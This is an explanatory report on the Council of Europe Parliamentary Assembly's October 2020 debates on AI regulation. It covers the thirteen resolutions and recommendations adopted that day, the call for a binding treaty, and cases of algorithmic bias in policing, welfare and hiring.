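# The Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly's AI debates of 22 October 2020 and the call for a binding treaty

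## The session and the thirteen texts it adopted

On 22 October 2020 a group of European parliamentarians met by videoconference to debate seven reports on artificial intelligence (AI). The reports covered democracy, policing and criminal justice, discrimination, brain-computer interfaces, healthcare, labour markets and autonomous vehicles. The group adopted six resolutions and seven recommendations the same day in the name of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The biggest request in these thirteen texts was for a binding international treaty on AI, and the Council of Europe opened one for signature in 2024.

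The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It is not part of the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. In 2020 it had 47 member states, including Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) brings together members of the 47 national parliaments. It debates and advises but cannot make law. Only the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, can have a treaty drafted and adopt it, so the Assembly has to persuade the Committee if it wants one. It has done so before. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a leaflet about the October texts, the Assembly points out that many of the organisation's conventions, including the European Convention on Human Rights, started with its own members.

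The Assembly acts mainly through resolutions and recommendations. It uses resolutions to state its position and to call for action, usually by the member states, which remain free to ignore the call. It addresses recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which must reply but need not do what the Assembly wants. On 13 October, nine days before the AI debates, the Dutch member Petra Stienen complained that the Assembly often votes for reports and then leaves them in a drawer, according to PACE's *Standing Committee Minutes* (2020).

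The Committee of Ministers had already set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in September 2019 to examine "the feasibility and potential elements of a legal framework" for designing, developing and applying AI. The framework was to be based on the Council of Europe's existing standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, but CAHAI's mandate did not include drafting it. *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles* (Altunyaldiz, 2020) describes CAHAI as combining government representatives with an unusually large number of people from companies, civil society and universities. At its first meeting, on 18–20 November 2019, CAHAI decided that its feasibility study needed a map of the risks and opportunities of AI. That work was still going on in October 2020, and the Assembly mentioned CAHAI in all seven of its recommendations, in effect lobbying the committee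 before it reached its conclusions.

### How the reports came about

The labour report has the earliest origin. On 10 December 2018 the Assembly's Committee on Social Affairs, Health and Sustainable Development tabled a three-paragraph motion, PACE's *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2018). The committee wondered what human work would look like once machines took over more of it, and it raised the possibility of a Council of Europe legal instrument before CAHAI existed.

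In April 2019 the Assembly adopted a text on its own future role. As Tiny Kox, leader of the Unified European Left group, reminded colleagues in the October 2020 debate, the Assembly had decided to concentrate on finding out which new conventions the Council of Europe needed, and had picked AI as one of the challenges. Also in April 2019, the Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy began its report on democracy after a discussion with Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe official in charge of information society. The committee's chair, the British member Dame Cheryl Gillan, recalled that the hearings with experts began face to face and then moved online, where the rapporteur (the member who prepares a report and presents it in debate) also met the big technology companies.

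The vehicles report shows the whole procedure. Ziya Altunyaldiz, a Turkish member, tabled a motion on 7 March 2019. The Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights received it on 12 April and made him rapporteur on 29 May. In November the committee heard three experts in Berlin: an official from the German transport ministry, the director of a Berlin AI laboratory and a lawyer from the Law Commission in London. Altunyaldiz had planned to visit a research centre, but the pandemic prevented it. The committee adopted his two drafts unanimously on 9 September 2020, and they came up for debate six weeks later.

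Other rapporteurs did their own fieldwork. Olivier Becht, a French member, visited companies in Silicon Valley for his report, *The brain-computer interface* (2020). Boriss Cilevičs of Latvia talked at length with British police officers who already used AI and with their ethics advisers. The Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination held a hearing on welfare systems. PACE reported that this committee, too, then adopted its drafts unanimously.

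Debating all seven reports on one day fitted a new approach that Rik Daems, the Assembly's Belgian president, called "going thematic" when he opened the session. The Assembly would examine a single subject through the different human rights it touched, as it had done with Covid-19 the week before. Outsiders gave different totals for the reports. Ángel Gurría, then head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told the members on 12 October that he knew of eight AI reports. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention* listed five, omitting those on discrimination and brain-computer interfaces.

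### The day of the debates

The whole Assembly would normally have met in Strasbourg that October, but Covid-19 made that impossible, so the Standing Committee met instead. This committee acts for the Assembly between plenary sessions. It consists of the Assembly's president and vice-presidents and the chairs of its political groups, national delegations and committees, about 60 people. The October meeting was "enlarged" only in that every Assembly member could speak, while voting was still limited to Standing Committee members, according to PACE's *‘Enlarged’ Standing Committee* (2020). Going by the list of participants, only two of the seven AI rapporteurs sat on the Standing Committee: Cilevičs and Becht, who both chaired committees. The other five presented texts on which they could not vote.

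The Assembly held two joint debates on AI. The morning debate covered democracy, criminal justice and discrimination, and the afternoon debate covered brain-computer interfaces, healthcare, labour markets and autonomous vehicles. In between, members discussed Belarus and questioned the Greek minister who then chaired the Committee of Ministers.

Almost everyone who spoke on AI welcomed the reports and wanted rules of some kind. The British members gave the morning's most concrete example. That summer the United Kingdom had cancelled school exams because of Covid-19 and used an algorithm to work out grades, then abandoned it when the results proved unacceptable. John Howell remarked that "algorithm" was no longer a popular word at home, and Sir Roger Gale quoted the prime minister's phrase, a "mutant algorithm". Gillan said this had been many people's first, unpleasant encounter with an algorithm,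 and that without visible safeguards there would be a backlash against the technology as a whole. All three still insisted that AI had large benefits, and the example may have worked so well because it came from people who wanted the technology to succeed.

The morning debate also returned repeatedly to the war over Nagorno-Karabakh between Armenia and Azerbaijan, both member states, in which drones played a large part. The Armenian member Hovhannes Igityan asked whether the maker, the person who pressed the button or the person who gave the order is responsible if an AI-guided drone kills someone. He then accused Turkey and Azerbaijan of using such drones against people in Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijani members responded by citing the missile strikes on Ganja, their country's second city, which an Armenian member called fake news. About eleven of the 26 members who spoke from the floor discussed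 the conflict.

The chair intervened repeatedly, with little success. Lord Foulkes, a British member, said that both delegations had hijacked the debate and wanted the chair to mute their microphones. Momodou Jallow of Sweden asked anyone who did not intend to discuss AI to leave the speakers' list. None of the seven reports was about weapons, so Igityan's question got only a short answer. Cilevičs pointed to a 2015 resolution on drones and targeted killings, whose main idea, he said, was that responsibility always lies with humans. Speakers kept more to the subject in the afternoon, and Stefan Schennach of Austria, the rapporteur on labour markets, thanked them for it.

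Nobody voted against any of the thirteen texts, and the day's only abstention was on healthcare. The votes in favour ranged from 24 to 31 in the morning and from 28 to 33 in the afternoon, so roughly half or fewer of the some 60 members entitled to vote took part each time. This was a good turnout for that month. On 13 October, two texts on the effects of Covid-19, one on equality and one on migrants, had drawn 21 and 19 votes in favour. The number rose with every vote in the morning, which seems more likely to reflect members joining late than a preference for the later texts. The remote system may also have missed a few votes. The next day Gillan protested that it had failed to register hers.

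### What the texts have in common

The rapporteurs shared a working description of AI, which Cilevičs was careful not to call a definition. It covers computer systems that use statistical algorithms to process data from their environment and reach preset goals. People may write the algorithms' rules, or the computer may set the rules itself by analysing huge datasets and keep refining them as new data arrive.

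They also shared five ethical principles:

- transparency, including accessibility and explicability (people can find out how a system works and get an explanation they understand);
- justice and fairness, which rule out discrimination;
- human responsibility for decisions, so that someone is liable and people who suffer harm can get a remedy;
- safety and security;
- privacy and data protection.

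Cilevičs told the meeting that the rapporteurs had taken these from the elements that appear most often in the work of academics and national and international bodies. He did not think them controversial, and objections to any of them seem unlikely. A common appendix to the reports explains them further. But the Standing Committee voted on the resolutions and recommendations, only three of which contain the full list.

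The resolutions use the five principles differently. In Resolution 2341, PACE's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), they are part of a future binding instrument, which should make states respect them. In Resolution 2342, PACE's *Justice by algorithm* (2020), the Assembly treats them as the basis for any regulation, voluntary or mandatory, and calls on states to build national laws on them. Resolution 2343, PACE's *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2020), lists them in one long sentence as principles that must underpin all AI systems.

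The other texts follow the five common principles less closely. Resolution 2344, PACE's *The brain-computer interface* (2020), has its own seven principles for technology that reads or stimulates the brain. Some, such as privacy and safety, overlap with the common five, while others, such as the rule against using a device against a person's will, are specific to the field. PACE's *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2020) refers to "ethical benchmarks" that scholars have identified, without elaborating. PACE's *Legal aspects of “autonomous” vehicles* (2020) calls for the ethical standards for AI in general to apply to vehicles, but does not list them. The healthcare text only mentions a global consensus on essential principles. The leaflet's statement that the Assembly "endorsed" the five principles is therefore true, but several of the texts do not list them.

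### What the Assembly wanted from the Committee of Ministers

The recommendations matter most for the question of a treaty because they go to the only body that can produce one. They fall into two groups that differ widely.

The Assembly requested a legal instrument on three subjects. In Recommendation 2181, the companion to the democracy resolution and also titled *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), it asked the Committee of Ministers to "express its support" for preparing a legally binding instrument, possibly a convention. The instrument should cover the whole life cycle of AI systems and include ways to ensure that states implement it. In Recommendation 2185, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), the Assembly asked more directly that the Committee of Ministers instruct CAHAI to prepare the instrument, preferably a binding one, open to countries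 outside the Council of Europe. That would have changed CAHAI's mandate from studying to drafting. In Recommendation 2186, *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2020), the Assembly called for work to start on a "comprehensive European legal instrument". It suggested a convention but did not use the word "binding".

On the other four subjects the Assembly asked for much less. *Justice by algorithm* (2020), which deals with policing, *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2020) and *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles* (2020) requested only that the Committee of Ministers take the serious potential impact on rights into account "when assessing the necessity and feasibility" of a legal framework. Because necessity was still to be assessed, a government could follow all three recommendations and conclude that no framework was needed. *The brain-computer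 interface* (2020) mentioned only feasibility. It also requested that the Council of Europe's bioethics committee consider protecting "neurorights", proposed new rights over one's own mind, through a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights.

The table shows the votes in favour of each text. The Assembly adopted no resolution on healthcare because it included its advice to member states in the recommendation, as measures the Committee of Ministers should encourage them to take.

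| Subject | Rapporteur | Committee | Texts and votes in favour | Request to the Committee of Ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Deborah Bergamini (Italy) | Political Affairs and Democracy | Resolution 2341 (24); Recommendation 2181 (26) | Support the preparation of a legally binding instrument, possibly a convention |
| Policing and criminal justice | Boriss Cilevičs (Latvia) | Legal Affairs and Human Rights | Resolution 2342 (28); Recommendation 2182 (29) | Weigh the risks when assessing the necessity and feasibility of a legal framework |
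| Discrimination | Christophe Lacroix (Belgium) | Equality and Non-Discrimination | Resolution 2343 (30); Recommendation 2183 (31) | Weigh the risks when assessing the necessity and feasibility of a legal framework |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Olivier Becht (France) | Legal Affairs and Human Rights | Resolution 2344 (30); Recommendation 2184 (28) | Weigh the risks when assessing the feasibility of a legal framework; support work on neurorights |
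| Healthcare | Selin Sayek Böke (Turkey) | Social Affairs, Health and Sustainable Development | Recommendation 2185 (30, one abstention) | Instruct CAHAI to prepare a legal instrument, preferably binding |
| Labour markets | Stefan Schennach (Austria) | Social Affairs, Health and Sustainable Development | Resolution 2345 (31); Recommendation 2186 (30) | Launch the preparation of a comprehensive European legal instrument |
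| Autonomous vehicles | Ziya Altunyaldiz (Turkey) | Legal Affairs and Human Rights | Resolution 2346 (33); Recommendation 2187 (32) | Weigh the risks when assessing the necessity and feasibility of a legal framework |

The recommendations differ by committee. The three from Legal Affairs and the one from Equality are cautious, while the two from Social Affairs and the one from Political Affairs contain a request for an instrument. The committees probably did not disagree about the goal. Cilevičs, who chaired Legal Affairs, supported a Council of Europe instrument in the debate. But he presented his findings as material to help CAHAI decide whether an instrument was feasible and necessary, and his committee's wording leaves that decision open.

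Some members missed this distinction or chose to ignore it. In the afternoon Kox said that all the reports called for a new legally binding instrument, and Stienen, speaking for the liberal group, said the same of the four afternoon reports. Only the healthcare and labour recommendations contained such a call. The error has little effect on the Assembly's overall position, because the Standing Committee also adopted the democracy texts, which clearly call for an instrument. But it would be wrong to cite the texts on policing or vehicles as demands for a treaty. The leaflet also makes the request stronger. In it the Assembly calls on the Committee of Ministers "to elaborate" a binding instrument, whereas in Recommendation 2181 it had asked the Committee to support the preparation of one.

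## Policing, courts and discrimination

In its texts on policing and discrimination, the Assembly asked a good deal of the member states and little of the Committee of Ministers. Boriss Cilevičs, the rapporteur on policing, thought criminal justice needed particular care because the police and courts can watch, search, arrest and imprison people, and sometimes use lethal force. Human rights law requires judges to oversee these powers for the same reason. According to PACE's *Minutes* (2020), he told the meeting that a system recommending hotels does not raise the same concerns as one recommending whether to grant bail.

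### What goes wrong, and the proposed safeguards

In Resolution 2342, PACE describes several ways AI can fail in criminal justice and calls on states to take thirteen measures. Most of the measures address a specific failure, though PACE does not pair them. The underlying cases come from Cilevičs's report, Doc. 15156, which PACE published three weeks before the vote.

A company that sells a system to the police may use its intellectual property rights to keep the source code secret, and may even come to own the data that the system processes. Officers and suspects then cannot find out how the system reaches its results. Some systems are also too complex for anyone to understand fully, whatever the company discloses. The Assembly wants states to use only systems that they can examine and test "from within the place of operation", and to ensure that users and the people affected can get an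 explanation of how the system reaches its decisions. Two experts who spoke to the committee in Berlin, Michael Veale of University College London and Marion Oswald of Northumbria University, proposed on-site testing. They wanted public bodies to rule out commercial systems that do not allow it, and the Assembly's wording has the same effect.

Public bodies also need staff who can judge what they are buying. Veale pointed out that budget cuts make AI attractive to the police, and that developers then define the problem as whatever their product can solve. The Assembly therefore calls for in-house expertise in every public body that uses AI, and for confirmation that a system works before it goes into operation. Kent Police in England would have benefited from both. The force paid £100,000 a year from December 2012 to March 2018, more than £500,000 in total, for PredPol, a Californian program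 that forecasts where and when crimes are likely. Street crime reportedly fell by 6% during a four-month trial. The force eventually said that PredPol was good at forecasting crime, but that it was harder to show that the forecasts had reduced it.

PredPol also illustrates the problem of biased data. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and the company said that this ruled out civil rights violations. Cilevičs explained why critics disagree. If the police have long concentrated on one neighbourhood, they have recorded more of the crime there. The program then forecasts more crime in that neighbourhood, the police send more patrols, and the patrols record still more crime. If most residents belong to one ethnic group, their location stands in for ethnicity, even though the system has no data on ethnicity. A postcode can have the same effect. The result also looks objective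 because a computer produced it, which the Assembly calls "techwashing". The Assembly recommends human rights impact assessments, which are structured checks of how a system may affect people's rights. States should carry them out at the start and periodically afterwards, with particular attention to minorities and disadvantaged groups.

Officers and judges may also defer to a system because they are short of time, do not understand it or are reluctant to go against its advice. One example is HART (Harm Assessment Risk Tool), which the police in Durham, in northern England, developed with Cambridge researchers to predict whether people will commit new offences within two years of an arrest. Durham Police said trained officers remained responsible for every decision, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch doubted that officers would consistently overrule a tool designed to find cases they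 might miss. The Assembly's safeguards are weakest on this point. Explanations, in-house experts and judicial review all help, but none of the thirteen measures obliges an officer or judge to give independent reasons for a decision. Human responsibility appears only among the five principles on which states should base their laws.

Several systems together can also do harm that none would do alone, especially when one agency relies on another's results. The Assembly asks states to keep a register of all AI applications in the public sector and to check the register before adding a new one. It also asks them to think carefully before adding AI to older technology. Facial recognition, for example, turned networks of ordinary security cameras into a form of mass surveillance that went far beyond original expectations.

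### A risk score at a bail hearing

Cilevičs reported that courts in Florida used risk scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help decide whether to hold suspects until trial. COMPAS is a commercial system that estimates, among other things, how likely someone is to miss a court date or be arrested for a new serious crime. He also mentioned COMPAS and the British system HART in the debate, though the minutes record HART as "the British hard system".

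Under the Assembly's scheme, the score needs a legal basis, a stated purpose and evidence that it works in local conditions before the court starts using it. COMPAS might fall short on evidence, because the American news site ProPublica found it only somewhat more accurate than a coin flip across all crimes. The court's experts should also ask which mistakes the developers preferred. Durham Police chose a version of HART that made "cautious errors", wrongly rating more people as high risk in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. The same choice at a bail hearing could put more harmless people in jail, so a court should not leave it to a supplier.

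ProPublica found that COMPAS was wrong about equally often for black and white people, but was more likely to mistakenly rate black people as high risk and white people as low risk. Suppose a tool makes 30 mistakes in each of two groups of 100 people. In one group, 20 of the mistakes are false alarms and 10 are missed reoffenders, and in the other the numbers are reversed. The overall error rate is the same, but false alarms, which can deprive people of their liberty, are twice as common in the first group. An impact assessment that checked only overall accuracy would miss this. Critics disputed ProPublica's statistics, and one of them argued that the bias was in the justice system, not the tool. Cilevičs thought the damage to individuals was much the same either way, which seems right for a court deciding whether to use the score.

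The register matters because the police may have their own system. If a program like PredPol has sent more patrols to the suspect's neighbourhood, the suspect is more likely to have an arrest record, and that record may raise the suspect's risk score. The judge and the suspect should both be able to get an explanation of the score at the hearing. If the court can test the system on site, an expert could change the suspect's postcode, run the system again and see whether the score changes. The use of the score must also be open to judicial review.

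The scheme does not settle what should happen if the score fails these checks, since the Assembly sets no limit on errors and does not tell states to withdraw a biased system. Yet Cilevičs's own report contains a strong case for giving up such scores. In July 2019 a group of senior American researchers wrote that no available tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's, and that technical fixes would not solve the problems. A year later the Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit organisation that had promoted risk scores as a way to reduce cash bail, reversed its position. Fewer people were detained before trial, but about 50% of those detained were still black and 30% white. Judges on Ohio's supreme court also declined to recommend the tools. This evidence is American, and most of these tools do not learn from data, but a European score that relied on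 arrest records could easily have the same flaw.

### Conditions instead of bans

The Assembly did not ask states to stop using the most dangerous systems. Resolution 2342 mentions facial recognition and predictive policing only in a list of existing applications, and a state that met the Assembly's conditions could use both. Cilevičs told the meeting that systems predicting individual behaviour carry the most risk, but the Assembly applied the same conditions to them as to a Dutch system that searches old unsolved cases for evidence worth re-examining.

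The Dutch system shows why a general ban would have had little appeal. Without it, officers might need weeks to do the same work on a single case, with little chance of success. Even this use raised a legal problem. The police kept old data longer than the law allowed. The government accepted this, but Cilevičs was not sure that it complied with data protection principles. The Assembly's demand for a sufficient legal basis addresses this problem.

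No member in the debate proposed banning either technology. The Swiss member Cottier, speaking for the liberal group, wanted the police and courts to use AI as an aid, and asked for a balance between limiting risks and encouraging innovation.

Conditions can stop a bad system, but only if somebody has the power and the will to reject it. The best evidence for relying on them comes from the West Midlands in England, where an ethics committee advises the police on new data projects. It accepted one proposal only in its third version and rejected others, including a predictive model that had drawn feedback from community groups. The police have always followed the committee's advice, but they do not have to. The committee also depends on the elected police commissioner, whose successor could abolish it.

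The campaign group Fair Trials wants firmer limits. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI), data and criminal justice* describes its campaign for the European Union's AI Act to include a ban as well as strong safeguards. Its *Automating Injustice* adds the reason that a police risk assessment can also lead to people being denied welfare or having their children taken away. These arguments concern the EU's law and not the Assembly's resolution, but they point to the same weakness, which is that a person may already have suffered consequences well outside the criminal case by the time a court reviews a prediction.

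### How AI discriminates and why it is hard to prove

Christophe Lacroix, the rapporteur on discrimination, left the courts largely to Cilevičs and looked at jobs, housing, credit and welfare. His report (Doc. 15151) contains the cases behind Resolution 2343, in which PACE attributes discrimination to both data and design.

Data reflect the society they come from. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of CVs and abandoned it in 2018 because it showed gender bias. Gaps in the data can do similar harm, as can proxies, which are facts used in place of unrecorded ones. Many states refuse to collect data on ethnicity, so researchers use country of birth instead. This misses families who have lived in a country for generations and still face discrimination because of their skin colour or language.

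A system's goal can also produce discrimination. Facebook let advertisers choose what its system should maximise, such as views, engagement or sales. The system would show homes for sale to a higher proportion of white users if that produced more engagement. In March 2019 the US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination, partly because advertisers could also deliberately hide housing adverts from users interested in "hijab fashion" or "Hispanic culture". Facebook agreed to changes, but researchers found that adverts for janitors and taxi drivers still reached a higher proportion of minorities, and adverts for preschool teachers and secretaries a higher proportion of women, even when advertisers had not targeted them that way.

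Victims of this kind of discrimination may never find out, because they cannot know which adverts they did not see. Those who do notice may not get an explanation. When Apple launched a credit card in 2019, hundreds of customers complained that men received credit limits many times higher than women in the same situation. Staff could only answer, "It's just the algorithm." Companies also treat their systems as trade secrets, which makes it harder for victims to build a case.

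Lacroix's most serious cases involved governments. The Dutch authorities used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud. In one pilot they compared data on 63,000 people on low-income benefits, none of them under suspicion, with their water use to see who lived alone. They found 42 cases of fraud, a rate of 0.07%. A Dutch court later ruled that the law behind SyRI did not sufficiently protect private life. Sweden gave up an automated system for jobseekers' reports in 2018 because 10 to 15% of its decisions were wrong. In the United Kingdom the authorities admitted that about 2% of monthly transactions in universal credit, which combines six benefits, produced incorrect results, amounting to tens of thousands of errors a month.

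Australia's Robodebt system was particularly harmful. From 2016 it compared tax data for a whole year with welfare recipients' fortnightly income. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months and nothing in the next six would seem to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the months on benefits. The system could treat the difference as a sign of overpayment, and the person then had to prove otherwise online or lose benefits. Some notices went to old addresses. Thousands of people wrongly lost payments, and there were reports of suicides.

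In the debate, Lacroix said that errors in Australia and the United Kingdom had eliminated 360 million euros of benefits. In his written report, the same figure refers to Australia alone and is an estimate of what the authorities tried to claim back (almost 600 million Australian dollars), not of the benefits they cut. The minutes summarise speeches, so the mistake may not be his.

Robodebt's central error also came from simple arithmetic, not biased training data. Lacroix had allowed for such cases by focusing on what automated systems do instead of how they work. But his hiring and advertising examples support the resolution's account of biased data and goals, while his welfare examples mainly support its demands for fair rules of proof and public oversight.

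The Assembly asks states to make sure their laws cover all discrimination through AI, including indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group. Victims should not face a disproportionate burden of proof. Lacroix recommended the EU's model of a shared burden, in which the victim presents facts that suggest discrimination and the other side must disprove it. Equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination, should have the powers and resources to support these cases.

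National parliaments should regularly debate the authorities' use of AI, require governments to notify them before deploying it and insist on a public register. The Assembly's policing resolution did not specify that the register should be public. Advance notice might not have changed much in the Netherlands, where parliament hardly debated SyRI despite warnings from the data protection authority. But it would make it harder for members to say they did not know a system was being introduced.

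The Assembly was more cautious about checks before deployment. It only invited companies and public bodies to test their systems and to consider building the capacity for impact assessments. Lacroix told the meeting that an independent expert body should check every system before use, but the resolution contains no such request.

### Later Council of Europe standards

The Committee of Ministers has since adopted standards in both fields. In 2024 it adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5*, which gives ethical and organisational guidance on AI in prisons and probation services. On 4 March 2026 it adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence*, a much closer counterpart to Lacroix's resolution. The table compares the 2026 recommendation with what the Assembly wanted in 2020.

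| Subject | Assembly, 2020 | Committee of Ministers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | A public register of the authorities' AI | Public registers of systems with a significant impact on human rights, or at least consideration of them |
| Impact assessments | A duty for states in policing; elsewhere an invitation to consider building capacity | Assessments by providers and users of AI, before deployment and repeatedly afterwards |
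| Burden of proof | No disproportionate burden on victims | Existing rules, or consideration of new ones that may shift the burden |
| Equality bodies | Powers and resources to support victims | Also a possible right to obtain information and test systems |
| Parliaments | Regular debates and notice before deployment | Adequate oversight, with regular debates where appropriate |
| Bans | None | An assessment, where relevant, of whether certain discriminatory uses need a moratorium or ban |

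The change on bans is the most striking. Equality bodies may now also point out uses that might need a ban. But the Committee dropped the idea of notifying parliament in advance, and in many of its requests it only asks states to "consider" something. It also exempted activities that directly concern national security, an exemption Germany had requested, according to a Council of Europe drafting record. This could matter for policing, since governments may defend surveillance on security grounds.

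The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* notes that the 2026 recommendation is not binding either. The recommendation's preamble does not mention the Assembly's 2020 resolution, so the similarities do not prove that the Assembly influenced it.

The Council of Europe has since produced guidelines for equality bodies and plans to collect examples of good practice during a mandate that runs until 2027, according to its *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*. PPC Land's *Council of Europe unveils AI discrimination playbook for regulators* reports that the guidelines cover welfare and law enforcement, and explain how to monitor practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) announced a tool for detecting algorithmic discrimination and finding redress. PACE reported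 that the Assembly's equality committee has also called for stronger regulation to protect women and girls, and warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

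## Brain-computer interfaces, healthcare, work and autonomous vehicles

The morning's rapporteurs mostly wrote about systems already in use, and could point to people those systems had harmed. Some of the technology discussed in the afternoon was still in a laboratory or on a test track. The afternoon's demands were also more varied, including new human rights, a tax on robots and a human rights check by the UN's vehicle experts.

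### Brain-computer interfaces and neurorights

A brain-computer interface combines a device that records or stimulates brain activity with an algorithm, the decoder, that extracts information from the recording or creates the stimulation signal. Some devices stay outside the skull, and others are surgically implanted. In his report for PACE, Olivier Becht explained that devices outside the skull could manage only simple two-way choices. Implants did better, but even the best monitored only hundreds of neurons in one area of the brain. A general-purpose interface would need to sample tens or even hundreds of thousands of sites.

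Josh Chartier, a researcher Becht met in California, was working on artificial speech for people who cannot talk. Finding the brain activity that corresponds to a particular word is extremely hard, so Chartier looked for the signals that control the vocal tract and turned those into sound. His volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had implants to monitor their seizures. Becht thought this method might raise fewer privacy concerns, because it works only if the user makes a conscious effort to speak.

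Other uses do not depend on the person's effort, and these worried the Assembly most. In Resolution 2344, it argues that the brain activity underlying conscious thought is a level of the self that nobody can hide or filter. A suspect can stay silent in a police interview but could not withhold an answer from a reliable brain-reading lie detector. The companies No Lie MRI and Cephos already sold brain scans as a test of truthfulness, though courts had not accepted them.

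Researchers had proposed four "neurorights" in response:

- **Cognitive liberty** is control over one's own consciousness. Freedom of thought lets people think what they like, while cognitive liberty would protect the brain's production of thoughts from outside interference.
- **Mental privacy** would stop others from observing a person's subconscious mental processes without consent.
- **Mental integrity** would protect people from "malicious brain-hacking", in which someone else gains control of their thoughts and actions.
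- **Psychological continuity** would protect a person's sense of remaining the same person over time.

The Assembly asked states to consider protecting these rights, and encouraged the Council of Europe's bioethics committee to look at an additional protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. If a state ratified such a protocol, people could bring cases against that state in the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding.

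The Assembly was also stricter here than on policing. It wanted a ban on research whose purpose is incompatible with human rights, and an impact assessment before anyone uses new neurotechnology. It suggested treating brain data like human organs, which nobody may trade. One principle seems badly drafted because it reserves decisions for people acting on their "natural (as opposed to enhanced or symbiotic) consciousness". Read literally, this could exclude someone with a brain implant, which is hard to reconcile with the Assembly's principle of equality.

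Many of the experts Becht met in California thought the existing technology posed no ethical risk. Becht accepted that current rules might be coping, but expected the technology to outgrow them soon. Alan Mardinly, research director at Elon Musk's implant company Neuralink, objected that a right to cognitive liberty might rule out ordinary advertising, which often exploits subconscious preferences, and addiction treatment, which interferes with a person's choice to consume.

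The main legal objection to creating new rights is that existing rights already provide the necessary protection. Andorno (2024) examined this objection for the Council of Europe's biomedicine committee in *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework*. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the European Court of Human Rights treats the Convention as a "living instrument" that it interprets in the light of present-day conditions. On that view, Article 8 already protects brain data. But the Court has also said that it cannot use this method to derive a right that was not originally in the Convention.

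Andorno thought Article 8 could cover brain data as written. He still thought waiting for judges was inadequate, since cases can take years and usually settle only one person's situation. Andorno is not neutral, since he and the bioethicist Marcello Ienca proposed the four rights in a 2017 article, but this makes his concession on privacy more persuasive. He found less existing protection for cognitive liberty, which no European or international human rights law specifically covers. He would also limit this right to refusing enhancement, because a right to receive it could oblige states to provide the devices.

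The lie detector is a case where a protocol might add protection. Article 8 allows states to restrict privacy when necessary to prevent crime, among other reasons, and a government could use that exception to defend scanning a suspect. A new right could omit the exception. But the existing protection against self-incrimination might already prevent this particular use, so the case for a protocol is weaker than the Assembly's phrase "unique and unprecedented threats" suggests.

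No draft protocol appears to have followed. The Committee of Ministers replied in February 2022, in a text published by PACE, that it fully agreed that the issues were important. It described a report by the bioethics committee and a round table with the OECD, subtitled "Do We Need New Rights?", but did not mention a protocol. Andorno's analysis, two years later, was a first step towards a guide to interpreting the existing rights.

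Becht had reported on Chile's plans to change its constitution and to bring brain data under the rules on organ donation. In 2021 Chile became the first country to legislate directly on such data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *What's on your mind?*

### Healthcare

AI was already used in medicine. Selin Sayek Böke noted in her report for PACE that some algorithms equalled or outperformed specialists at narrow tasks, such as finding signs of certain cancers in medical images. She was less sure that AI would make healthcare as a whole better, safer or easier to obtain, which "remains to be proven in real life". Private companies had done most of the research, and she wanted public authorities to take a more active part.

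In Recommendation 2185, PACE wants states to guarantee that AI never completely replaces human judgement, and that trained health professionals always validate decisions made with its help. This goes further than the policing resolution. Accuracy alone may not justify the validation requirement. If software reads a certain kind of scan better than a radiologist, a radiologist who overrules it will sometimes replace a correct result with a wrong one. The better argument is that the doctor may know things about the patient that aren't in the data, and can be held accountable for the decision.

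The Assembly did not explain how much checking counts as validation. A doctor with five minutes per patient could approve every recommendation and still comply. The rule also covers only "professional healthcare", so it does not apply to an app that someone uses alone at home. The Assembly complained that some commercial health apps exploit gaps in the law, but for these it proposed a national debate.

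Independent screening could catch some errors before a doctor sees them. The Assembly wanted evaluation of AI applications by independent institutions and a thorough authorisation process before deployment, especially in public health services. It also asked states to examine ways to certify every stage of design as well as the finished product.

The Assembly was less specific about liability. It asked states to clarify who is liable for the design, deployment, maintenance and use of AI systems, but did not suggest how to divide the blame. For example, if a doctor approves a system's wrong recommendation and the patient is harmed, the developer may have trained the system on too few similar patients, the hospital may have failed to update it, or the doctor may have missed an obvious mistake.

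The Assembly also admitted that two of its aims conflict. It called privacy and informed consent cornerstones of patients' rights, but said that restrictions on health data can distort an AI system's analysis and even cause errors. For example, family doctors might prescribe a new drug, and some of their patients might go to hospital with heart trouble months later. A system can detect the connection only if it can match the prescriptions with the hospital records. The Assembly found it "debatable" whether removing names or replacing them with codes was appropriate, and asked states to discuss how to balance the two aims.

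In its *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2185(2020)* (June 2021), the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights agreed that human rights should guide the use of AI in healthcare, and reminded states that the existing conventions applied until a dedicated instrument existed. But it had already postponed its own AI work until 2022 to avoid duplicating the work of other bodies, including the Assembly's Committee on Social Affairs, Health and Sustainable Development, which had produced the healthcare report and was asking for action.

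The steering committee did name three things it could do later:

- examine whether to update a 2016 recommendation on human rights and business, as the Assembly wanted;
- report on any gaps left by the Council of Europe's other bodies;
- write a toolkit of practical guidance for states on AI in healthcare, together with the bioethics committee.

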